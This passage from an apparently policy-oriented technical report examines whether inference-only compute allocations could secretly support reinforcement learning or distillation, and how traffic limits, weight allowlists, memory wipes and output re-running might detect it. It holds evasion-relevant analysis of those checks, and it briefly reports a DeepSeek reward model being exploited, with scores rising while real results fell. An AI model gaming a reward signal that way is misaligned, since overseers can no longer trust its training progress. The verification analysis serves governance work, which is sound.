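| IFEval, following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

Each year's AIME has thirty problems, so the largest gain is less than one extra problem solved. The model's instruction-following score fell by almost as much, probably because the team trained it only on mathematics and code. The model also never learned to keep to the answer lengths in its prompts, which was one of the goals.

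The model did improve at its training tasks, where rewards rose considerably. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gain elsewhere to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had, and suggests that a better starting model or better problems would have produced more. That is plausible, but the team did not train QwQ-32B at a single site with the same amount of computing, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall came from the starting model and how much from the distance between the machines. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can run across distant sites, but only weak evidence of how much capability this yields.

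### Sending only the weights that changed

A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte. Sending it once at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take nearly four hours, and the rollouts would fall far behind the trainer. Later systems avoid this by sending only the weights that have changed since the previous version.

Each update changes few of the weights on the generating machines, because those machines usually work with copies rounded to 16 bits, while the trainer stores each weight precisely. In the most common 16-bit format, the available values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. INTELLECT-2's learning rate, which roughly sets how far a weight moves in one update, was 0.0000003. At that rate, a weight of about 0.01 needs some 200 updates in the same direction to reach the next rounded value, so a single update changes only about one in 200 such weights in the rounded copy.

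Measurements agree with this estimate. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that about 1% of weights change in each update, and Jiang (2026), in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, says the share can be below 1%. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, found that more than 98% of the 16-bit weights were identical from one version to the next. In an example from its *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a full copy of the model takes up 1,024 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte), and the average change takes up 20.3. Even though the generating machines still receive an occasional full copy, total traffic over 50 updates falls by about 94%. Fireworks AI sells this service, so it has an interest in making it look easy, but the other measurements support its finding.

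These savings make ordinary connections fast enough for a trillion-weight model. INTELLECT-2's average link would carry Fireworks AI's 20.3 gibibytes in about five minutes. The links between cloud providers in *AuroraRL* run at up to 10 gigabits a second, and at that speed the transfer would take 17 seconds.

There are other ways to work around a slow connection. In *ECHO-2* (2026), the trainer sends the weights to a few machines, and each starts forwarding them down a chain of other machines before it has received them all. A trainer that can send ten times as fast as each machine can receive would supply ten chains at once. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes the grail system, in which outside contributors and the trainer exchange files about every six minutes. The trainer never waits for the contributors because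 it trains on a stock of recent rollouts, sampling the newer ones more often.

The machines that produce samples can differ in kind from the trainer. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, fourteen consumer Macs in four countries generate rollouts for a single Nvidia B200 accelerator over ordinary internet connections. The Macs use lower precision than the trainer, different software and weights a few versions old, a larger mismatch than most systems handle. Pluralis stopped at fourteen Macs because that was enough to keep the B200 busy.

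### Split runs at a trillion weights

The coding company Cursor used a split arrangement for a commercial product. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes how the company built a programming model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token, so about 32 billion weights are active at a time.

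Cursor first gave the model more pre-training, mostly on code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on software tasks. Fireworks AI ran the inference on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every update, the trainer uploaded the changed weights, a few gigabytes, to ordinary cloud storage. Each inference cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the model, with no direct connection to the training cluster. The inference clusters could switch to newer weights in the middle of a rollout. When parts of the inference service failed, the trainer kept running.

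Cursor therefore obtained its rollouts from another company's inference machines. Fireworks AI says that the deployment for a customer who brings its own trainer is "still a normal inference deployment, with a few RL-specific additions". In one addition, the inference machines returned a record of the experts they selected for every token. Without this record, tiny numerical differences can lead the trainer to select different experts, which disturbs training. A recipient that wanted the same refinement would also have to send this record out of the allocation, so its outgoing traffic would be larger than the text alone.

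Cursor reports much larger gains than Prime Intellect did. On Cursor's own programming test, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 47.3 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.7 for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repairs, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 when Cursor tested both models with its own software. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, so most of that last gain may come from differences in how the two companies ran the test.

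The additional pre-training accounts for an unknown part of the improvement. Cursor says performance rose steadily during the reinforcement learning, but its published comparisons with Kimi K2.5 combine the effects of both stages. In trials on a smaller model, more pre-training on code led to higher rewards in later reinforcement learning. The gain was largest on Cursor's main test, probably in part because Cursor drew that test from its own engineers' work and trained the model in a close copy of its own product.

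Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, spread its sample generation more widely. LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* dates the release of Cognition's SWE-1.7 model to July 8, 2026. Cognition built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and according to AI Tech Connect's *Kimi K2.7-Code*, the coding version of that model has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. The training cluster was in the United States, and ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's research lead, places the generating clusters in the United States, Canada, Malaysia and Australia. Cognition did this because it could rent several smaller clusters sooner than one large one.

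*Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (Baronio, 2026), a conference talk by a Cognition engineer, also describes sending compressed weight changes between data centres. ZenML's summary adds that Cognition's early training methods could barely tolerate old weights, and that better methods let it keep its inference machines fully occupied. The summary says SWE-1.7 competes with much larger models at lower cost, but it gives no score for Kimi K2.7 for comparison, so the size of the gain is unclear.

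### The same software inside one data centre

A system can separate generation from training and still keep both in one place. In *Laminar* (2025), they run on different machines that share a very fast network. The weights of a 72-billion-parameter model reach 127 relay machines in under 1.6 seconds. SHARDCAST took about 500 times as long to deliver a model less than half that size.

Prime Intellect also used PRIME-RL for its later model, INTELLECT-3, but this alone is not evidence that distant machines took part, because the software works equally well within one building. The useful evidence about inference-only allocations comes from runs whose developers state where the machines generating samples were, as Cursor and Cognition do.

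### Why pre-training is harder to split

In pre-training, the accelerators must pool their gradients at every update. The gradient of a 32-billion-weight model is about as large as its weights, so sending it over INTELLECT-2's average connection would also take about 14 minutes. INTELLECT-2 needed to deliver weights only once every eight updates, and other work continued during the transfer. A pre-training run that exchanged gradients over this connection at each of 100,000 updates would spend more than two and a half years on the transfers.

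Developers can reduce this traffic with a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains separately for many updates before the sites combine their accumulated changes. Jaghouar and colleagues say such methods can cut communication by up to a hundredfold, though communication becomes a bottleneck again as models grow. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) reported on Decoupled DiLoCo, in which sites communicate during longer stretches of computing. It completed a training run more than 20 times faster than conventional methods of synchronizing sites, over connections no faster than those of the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes large technology companies linking gigawatt data centres so that a run needing ten gigawatts could use ten sites instead of one.

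Distributed pre-training may therefore become practical, which would weaken the premise that frontier training needs a single enormous site. But every site would still be training, so a recipient that joined its allocation to such a run would be computing gradients on supervised machines and breaking the condition. In split reinforcement learning, the supervised machines run only the forward pass, so a condition that prohibits only training would not cover them.

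Interruptions also disrupt pre-training more than reinforcement learning. If one group of accelerators drops out of a conventional pre-training run, the others have to wait or reorganise. If a machine generating rollouts drops out, the trainer loses that machine's unfinished rollouts and continues with those from the other machines.

### What nobody has yet shown

Composer 2 and SWE-1.7 extended split reinforcement learning to models with about a trillion weights, at least for mixture-of-experts models with 32 billion weights active at once. A year ago, it seemed to work only for models with tens of billions of weights. Composer 2 came close to the leading models of its time on programming, though Cursor thinks those models were probably larger.

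The evidence is thinner for a frontier model that is strong across many subjects. Cursor, Cognition and Prime Intellect all started from a finished open model that another company had pre-trained. Their runs show how much a developer can improve a capable model in mathematics or programming, but a recipient without a comparable starting model would first have to obtain or train one. None of the three has published a full-scale comparison of a split run with a single-site run on the same computing budget. Cursor's report and ZenML's summary of the Cognition talk also omit the number of accelerators on each side, so a provider cannot use those results to work out how small the training cluster could be.

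These developers could also replace the weights on their generating machines whenever they liked. INTELLECT-2 did so about every 21 minutes, and Fireworks AI's system takes a few minutes to distribute a new version. A recipient would need the same freedom on supervised hardware, and a provider could refuse it.

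## Frequent weight updates as a sign of reinforcement learning

A recipient that splits reinforcement learning between sites has to keep sending new weights to the machines that generate its rollouts. A company serving a model to customers usually keeps the same weights for weeks or months, because customers want consistent behavior. Frequent weight updates are therefore a possible sign that an inference-only allocation is supplying rollouts to a trainer elsewhere. This sign is useful only if trainers cannot work with old weights for long, and if an inspector can detect updates without making the hardware unsuitable for ordinary customers.

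### Why old weights stop being useful

A model's policy is how it chooses its next token. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates the trainer has made since the version of the model that wrote it. Training is on-policy when staleness stays at or near zero, and off-policy when the rollouts come from a much older version or from a different model, as in ordinary distillation.

At w = 0.74, the toy model was right 68% of the time and answered "7 × 8 =" with three replies of "56" and one of "54". Suppose those four rollouts reach the trainer late, after other updates have raised the model's success rate to just over 81%. The model is now more than 1.2 times as likely to write "56" as when it wrote the batch, so the ratio ρ for the right answers is above the ceiling in GRPO's clip function. For "54", ρ has fallen to 0.58, below the floor of 0.8. Clipping removes all four contributions,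 so the late batch does not change the weight.

A trainer could drop the clip and correct for staleness exactly by weighting each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. This works badly for long answers, because the ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 10,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the rollout becomes about 22,000 times more likely, and a few such rollouts would outweigh the rest of the batch. Trainers therefore usually clip token by token and limit how stale a rollout may be.

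Real models change much less in one update than the toy model does, so a short delay does little harm, as the small-scale test before INTELLECT-2 and Cognition's later training methods suggest. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal assessment of ways to enforce an inference-only rule, gives the most permissive estimate: refreshing the weights every few hours would probably do no harm. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the experiments do not show how a day's delay would affect a large model.

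### How long a refresh takes

A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte. If the provider limits each rack (a cabinet holding, for example, 72 accelerators) to receiving 10 megabytes a second, a full copy takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to arrive. The same assessment puts the usual interval between refreshes at a few minutes. INTELLECT-2 was slower, at 21 minutes per round, but its trainer would still have completed 79 rounds before the full copy arrived.

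The rollouts would be staler than that figure suggests, because the machines keep using each version until the next one arrives. If a delivery takes d rounds and a new version arrives every k rounds, rollouts start between d and d + k − 1 rounds stale. If each delivery starts as soon as the last one ends, d and k are both 79, so rollouts start 79 to 157 rounds stale, compared with the two rounds that Jaghouar and colleagues accepted for INTELLECT-2.

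These figures fall sharply if the trainer sends only the weights that have changed. Under a limit of 10 megabytes a second, the average change in Fireworks AI's example, 20.3 gibibytes, takes 36 minutes to arrive. That would still hold back a trainer that updates every few minutes, because new versions would queue up faster than they could be delivered. But a refresh every 36 minutes is not far from INTELLECT-2's pace. A limit that seems low enough to prevent updates with full copies may therefore only slow them down when the trainer sends changes, so a provider has to set the limit according to the size of the changes.

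### Limits on traffic between machines

The simplest check counts the bytes that pass between groups of machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype using two servers with two Nvidia A100 accelerators each. A small program on each server reported its network traffic every 15 seconds. When they trained a model across the two servers, traffic between the servers averaged about 1 gigabyte a second. During inference, it averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, or 100,000 times less.

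They expect the gap to remain at full scale. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, so its gradient takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per entry. If each machine group sends one gradient and receives one every ten seconds, it needs about 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 accelerators, each generating 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, needs only 1.4 megabytes a second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second for hardware like theirs, and an alert whenever traffic exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour. They also tried DiLoCo with 500 updates between exchanges, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alert.

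Their report is much more cautious about reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that the mechanism may not be effective there and leaves the full analysis to later research. Its measurements do show that loading a model onto the servers exceeded the 1 megabyte limit, even in inference tests that broke no rule. A one-terabyte copy is 500 times the hourly alert threshold, and Fireworks AI's 20.3-gibibyte change is about eleven times the threshold. An inspector with this equipment would therefore see a refresh of either size, but could not use the counter alone to distinguish it from a machine reloading its old model after a restart.

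This check places little burden on an honest operator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. An inspector learns only the volume and timing of the traffic, which can stay encrypted. Their prototype has obvious gaps, since it ran on four accelerators and reported through software that the operator controls.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* is a design brief for a looser version, which nobody has yet built or attacked. The design would divide a data centre into pods, each just large enough to run the biggest permitted model, and limit traffic into and out of each one. It would also send each customer request to a random pod, making it harder for pods to cooperate on a training run. The proposed limit is 125 megabytes a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. That figure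 allows for customers who submit many images and comes from an appendix the company generated with an AI research tool. The same appendix estimates that an operator trying to pre-train a model ten times larger than today's would need at least 350 times as many accelerators.

Lucid Computing designed its limit to stop pre-training, and refreshes would pass under it fairly easily. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* instead looks for the lowest limit that text services could tolerate. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month on hardware equivalent to about 3 million H100s, or roughly 20 kilobytes a second for a rack of 100. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would be about five times that. The table gives the time needed to deliver a one-terabyte copy and Fireworks AI's average change under each limit.

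| Limit | Proposed by | Full copy | Changed weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 116 days | 2.5 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 11.6 days | 6 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | Example above | 28 hours | 36 minutes |
| 125 megabytes a second | Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours | 3 minutes |

The lowest limit would hold back even compressed refreshes, but it would also confine the allocation to text. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had their small cluster generate pictures, traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A hospital sending scans to a model, or a firm using one to process video, would hit the limit without doing anything suspicious. Incoming and outgoing traffic can have different limits, and the incoming limit is the one that matters for refreshes.

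### Lists of approved weights

A list of approved weights lets an inspector identify the model that a machine is loading, which a byte counter cannot do. The operator runs each weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and adds the fingerprint to the list. Changing one weight produces a different fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, so the operator can keep its model secret. Before a rack loads a file, equipment that the inspector trusts recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is on the list.

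Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, includes approval before deployment among the rules that the United States and China might adopt, and would apply it to models that a company uses only internally. A model might get approval by passing a standard set of evaluations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a similar arrangement to handle the traffic from loading models. The weights would first go to a server that the inspector trusts, which would confirm that the operator may use them and then forward them above the usual traffic limit.

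Any such list would make reinforcement learning difficult, because a two-week run at 21 minutes a round produces 960 versions of the model, and each needs its own entry. If approval took a day, each version would be 69 rounds out of date before its first rollout. A provider that did not want to judge models could instead limit how many entries a recipient may add each month.

A list of approved weight files would burden operators that need to change a model quickly. A company might discover that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and want to replace the weights the same afternoon, so the rules would need an urgent route, perhaps with a small monthly quota. The list alone also can't show what a rack does after loading an approved file, so the inspector needs other evidence that the rack is still using the listed weights.

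### Memory wipes

A memory wipe clears whatever a machine has accumulated, and the operator then reloads an approved copy over a separate fast connection. The hard part is proving that the wipe happened when the inspector does not control the hardware. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a method that fills the memory with numbers and then checks that they are there.

The inspector sends a short starting value, from which the machine calculates a series of numbers that fills all the available memory. Each number depends on several earlier ones. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. If the machine had stored something else at one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing number. In Amodo Design's set-up, that takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor they tested can do only about 40,900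 in a millisecond. A correct reply in time therefore shows that the location held the requested number and nothing else.

Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system this way would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks, which are much slower. The drive it tested was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours. The firm is looking at whether data centres could keep storage outside the trays.

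Wipes work best combined with a traffic limit. Between two wipes, a rack can receive at most the limit multiplied by the interval. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second and a daily wipe, that is 864 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte copy would never finish arriving. Keeping out a single 20.3-gibibyte change at the same limit would require a wipe every 36 minutes, which is less than the 43 minutes a wipe takes. At 100 kilobytes a second, a daily wipe would be more than enough, because only 8.6 gigabytes could arrive in between. A daily wipe takes up 3% of a rack's time, plus the time to reload.

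Wipes also make each refresh larger. After a wipe, the rack goes back to the approved weights, and the recipient would have to send everything training has changed since that version. This might be a fiftieth of the model at the start of a run, but it could approach a full copy after hundreds of updates.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a harder standard, partly because it allows for models much smaller than a trillion weights. It estimates that inspectors would need to wipe servers every few minutes and erase more than 99.99% of the memory, and describes this as possibly impractical within a year. Amodo Design hopes to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, so erasing enough memory may prove easier than wiping it often enough. Frequent wipes would also interrupt service for ordinary customers and erase any stored record of a conversation, so the model would have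 to read the conversation again from the start.

### Re-running a sample of outputs

An inspector can check whether an operator is using the weights it claims to use by re-running the model. The operator declares which model it is running and records every input and output. The inspector runs the declared model on a random sample of those inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. A rollout from updated weights would fail the comparison, because the declared model does not produce the same numbers. Prime Intellect's TOPLOC applied the same principle to volunteers' machines.

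The inspector first has to know that the record is complete and unedited. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world to hash all the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and must produce the matching portion on request. A passive optical splitter on the inspector's line gives the operator a copy of the signal, so it can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Cankaya and colleagues point out that these devices do not prevent undeclared work inside the building, but incoming weights would leave an entry in the record that the operator has to explain.

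Outputs were hard to compare until recently because the same model can give slightly different numbers on two machines. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which an accelerator adds thousands of numbers affects the last digits. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this order is nearly always predictable. With the same accelerator model, software versions, number format and division of work between accelerators, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on machines rented from different companies. Only the number of requests the machine handles together changes from moment to moment, and recording it requires storing only one integer per forward pass. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed weights, which add numbers in the order they arrive. An earlier method made results identical regardless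 of the number of requests, but it slowed inference by about 20%.

Because the comparison is exact, an inspector needs to re-run only a small sample of outputs. If a fraction f of the outputs come from undeclared weights and the inspector re-runs n outputs chosen at random, the chance of missing every undeclared one is (1 − f)ⁿ. If rollouts make up half of an allocation's output, ten re-runs would catch at least one with a probability of 99.9%. If they make up 1%, it takes about 500 re-runs to reach 99.3%. Both samples are tiny next to the millions of requests a data centre handles, so re-running them adds little expense. Cankaya's system overview also relies on the point that a single detection is enough to catch a government cheating in secret.

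The main burdens on honest operators would be extra storage, extra equipment and exposure of private data. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a system that costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. To protect customers' conversations, he would do the re-runs in an isolated facility that gives the inspector only an answer in an agreed format. He also warns that a mismatch could be a false alarm caused by a hardware fault or an error in the inspector's own software. An agreement that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon collapse, so both sides need a procedure for investigating mismatches before monitoring starts.

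### How well the checks would work together

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would use all four checks. It would remove the fast network between racks and limit traffic on the remaining connections, wipe memory periodically, and re-run a sample of outputs with approved weights and inference software. The checks reinforce one another because the traffic limit makes the wipes effective, the list of approved weights and software gives the re-runs a reference, and the re-runs show whether the racks are still using what is on the list.

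Public assessments are less confident about how soon any of this would be ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that existing prototypes would hardly slow training, mainly because of reinforcement learning. According to the paper, any one of three stronger measures would probably make training impractical with today's methods, and would take developers at least a year to overcome. The first is wiping memory every few minutes. The second is re-running outputs accurately enough that less than 0.01% of the traffic goes unexplained, compared with about 1% in current prototypes. The third is having the inspector estimate how much computing the declared requests needed and check that it comes to more than 95% of what the machines could do.

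The 95% figure rests on a guess that a government might hide about 5% of its computing power in secret data centres. A recipient that could divert less than that from its allocation would gain little compared with the hardware it had already hidden. Plan A's more optimistic estimate is that unmonitored hardware could be as little as 0.1% of the world's total. If that is right, diverting even 5% of the monitored hardware would give a cheater fifty times what it had hidden, and the accounting would have to be far more exact. The other checks must therefore become stricter as secret data centres become easier to find.

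The assessment's author later became more hopeful, adding a note that accounting and re-running are probably workable at short notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is hopeful about the longer run. It describes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical and use network taps, power sensors and security features built into the chips. The paper expects that determined states could circumvent these until research has progressed substantially. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, and would need less preparation. These may suit refreshes quite well, because replacing a model every half hour for weeks takes engineers, who would know that this is not how one serves customers.

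### Operators that change weights for ordinary reasons

Frequent weight updates are weaker evidence of reinforcement learning when a company serves many versions of a model. Customers often want a version adapted to their own documents or style, and the usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. A 4,096-by-4,096 block of weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for that block uses two 4,096-by-16 matrices, which contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. An adapter can therefore be about the same size as a compressed reinforcement-learning update, and counting bytes can't distinguish them.

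Customers' adapters can arrive about as often as reinforcement-learning updates. If a company has 1,000 customers and each replaces its adapter once a month, the company loads a new one every 43 minutes on average. An inspector who relied on frequency alone would have as much reason to suspect this company as to suspect a recipient running reinforcement learning at half INTELLECT-2's speed.

The history of the versions ought to be more informative than their number. In reinforcement learning, each version permanently replaces the one before, whereas customers' adapters exist side by side and each stays in service for weeks. A list of when each entry came into use and when the operator retired it would show the difference without revealing any weights. Registering a thousand adapters a month is a burden if people have to approve them, so a provider might prefer to set aside part of the allocation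 for adapters and apply strict rules to the rest. Lucid Computing expects many LoRA services to run under its design with little difficulty, though customers could no longer do the fine-tuning inside the pods.

Restrictions on new weights would barely affect some operators. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities for national security and emergency response, with strict partitions and one-way data links to protect models from theft by foreign governments. A user that accepts those conditions for its own protection could probably tolerate a day's wait for a new model. The same wait would be much harder for a start-up that adjusts its product every morning, and a provider that wants to support ordinary businesses will have many more recipients like the start-up.

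### When the weights stay the same

Every check in this section depends on a change of weights or a difference between the declared model and the one in use, so none would detect a recipient using a single approved model to write training data for months. The model file matches the approved list, the rack reloads the same weights after each wipe, and re-running any sampled output reproduces it exactly. The only traffic is prompts going in and text coming out, as with any inference service.

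## Training on text written by a fixed model

A recipient that keeps one approved model on its allocation can still save the model's output and train a student model on it elsewhere. The recipient loses one advantage of reinforcement learning, because the text doesn't adapt as the student improves. But it never needs to refresh the weights on its allocation, and it can move the text to its outside cluster at any pace. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a student can learn from text that another model wrote earlier.

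### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A student can learn from a teacher's probabilities or from its text, and the two require very different access. With probabilities, the teacher reads a passage and, at each position, gives a probability p(x) to every token x that might come next. The student reads the same passage and produces its own probabilities, q(x). The loss at that position is

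L = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible token. It is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. The toy teacher with w = 3 answers "56" to "7 × 8 =" with a probability of 95%, and a student at w = 0 gives that answer 50%. The loss therefore starts at 0.50, and training lowers it until the student's weight is also 3. Trainers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, by dividing the scores behind them by a number called the temperature, so that the teacher's less likely tokens count for more. At a temperature of 2, the toy teacher's 95% becomes 82%.

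When the student trains on text alone, it gets only the token the teacher sampled, and the loss is −ln q(x) for that token. The teacher samples each token with probability p(x), so with enough text this loss pushes the student to the same result as training on the teacher's probabilities. With little text, the result is noisy. The toy teacher's hundred lines gave the student a weight of 2.9, but another hundred could easily have given 2.6 or 3.5, whereas the teacher's probabilities, given once, are enough to get 3.

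Learning from probabilities requires the teacher's weights, or a service that returns the full list of probabilities, and the student normally has to divide text into the same tokens as the teacher. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, including the full lists would also increase the size of a 10,000-token answer from about 40 kilobytes to 2.6 gigabytes. The traffic limits proposed for inference-only hardware would slow that transfer considerably. Sending only the twenty most likely tokens at each position would still take about thirty times as much data as the text. Learning from text requires only the output that any customer receives, and it works regardless of the teacher's design. The experiments below all use text.

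### What a fixed model can do for a trainer

The most direct use of a fixed model is to write worked solutions for a student to imitate. The recipient can improve on the teacher's average by having the teacher attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct attempts. If a grader removes the five answers of "54" from the toy teacher's hundred lines, the remaining 95 all read "56". The student's loss then keeps falling as its weight rises, so with enough training the student would exceed the teacher's 95%.

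The model can also write the problems. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier methods that do this. In Self-Instruct, a model generates and filters its own instruction-following examples, and in Absolute Zero, it trains on mathematics and programming problems it writes itself.

Finding even a small set of good problems can take a lot of inference. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers in one stage of reinforcement learning. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and the set had to cover many subjects. If one candidate in fifty qualified, and judging each candidate's difficulty took 16 attempts, finding 4,000 questions would take 3.2 million attempts.

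A fixed model can grade another model's answers when no program can. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes two ways of using an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, as a judge. For some problems, V3 compared an answer with a known solution. For open-ended requests, it compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and trained a separate scoring model on 66,000 of them. The scoring model was easy to exploit, and its scores kept rising during training while R1's results in programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used it for only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

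A fixed model on the inference-only allocation takes less work off the outside cluster by grading text than by writing it. If the student changes while the grader stays fixed, the student's rollouts have to come from the outside cluster or from machines that receive the student's new weights. The allocation then supplies only the judgements, which may be a few tokens per rollout.

The fourth use is to prepare text for pre-training, by filtering out poor web pages or rewriting them to read more like a textbook. Filtering takes less accelerator time, since reading a token takes far less than writing one. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. When it generated training data for R1, it obtained about 860,000 usable tokens per accelerator-hour. At that rate, rewriting all of V3's pre-training text would take about 17 million accelerator-hours. A smaller model could do the rewriting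 much faster, and a developer might rewrite only part of the text.

Rewritten text does little for a recipient whose outside cluster is small. Pre-training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, whoever wrote it, so the recipient saves computing only if better text lets it train on fewer tokens. DeepSeek did not deliberately use synthetic text to pre-train V3. It used only web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers may have passed on some of the models' knowledge, though DeepSeek gives no estimate of the effect. Synthetic text can reach pre-training even when a developer does not set out to use it, so its contribution is hard to isolate.

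### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

After the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek had the resulting model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct solutions, except those that mixed languages or had long, unreadable paragraphs. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general work, many of them from V3's training data. People checked the reasoning that models had written for some of these. The finished set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. About half of the examples were mathematics and a quarter were code.

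Creating the data took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used for all of R1's post-training. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. As plain text, the set is about 17 gigabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, the tightest limit anyone has proposed for a rack, one rack could send it out in about two days.

DeepSeek then used the set to train six openly available models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It trained each for two or three passes through the examples, without reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the students are ordinary dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The table gives their scores and R1's in per cent.

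| Model | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | MATH-500, mathematics | GPQA Diamond, science | LiveCodeBench, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
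| R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek did not publish the six models' scores from before this training. For the 32-billion-weight student, the closest available baseline is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the same model that Alibaba trained to follow instructions. It scores 26.7 on AIME 2024, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond.

A very small cluster could do the training. By the rule of thumb, training a model with 32 billion weights on 4.3 billion tokens for two or three passes takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 25% of peak speed, that is 1,900 to 2,800 hours on one H100. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, could finish in five to seven days.

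DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight base model with reinforcement learning, to see whether it could match the distilled student without a teacher. The run made more than 10,000 updates with 512 rollouts each, or over five million rollouts. The updated model generated new rollouts after every 16 updates, which required more than 600 weight refreshes. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, 55.0 on GPQA Diamond and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled student on each. In this case, a recipient that could not refresh weights would have lost nothing by distilling instead. However, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which has about twenty times as many weights as the student and had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

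The same report also describes a student as large as its teacher. DeepSeek trained V3's base model, as it stood after pre-training, on the 800,000 examples. The base model had solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 at the start of an earlier experiment. After training, it solved 78.1%, while the version of R1 that had written most of the examples solved 74.0%. Student and teacher scored within about a point of each other on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code, the student scored 44.8 and the teacher 25.6. DeepSeek attributes the gap to the general and software-engineering examples it had added.

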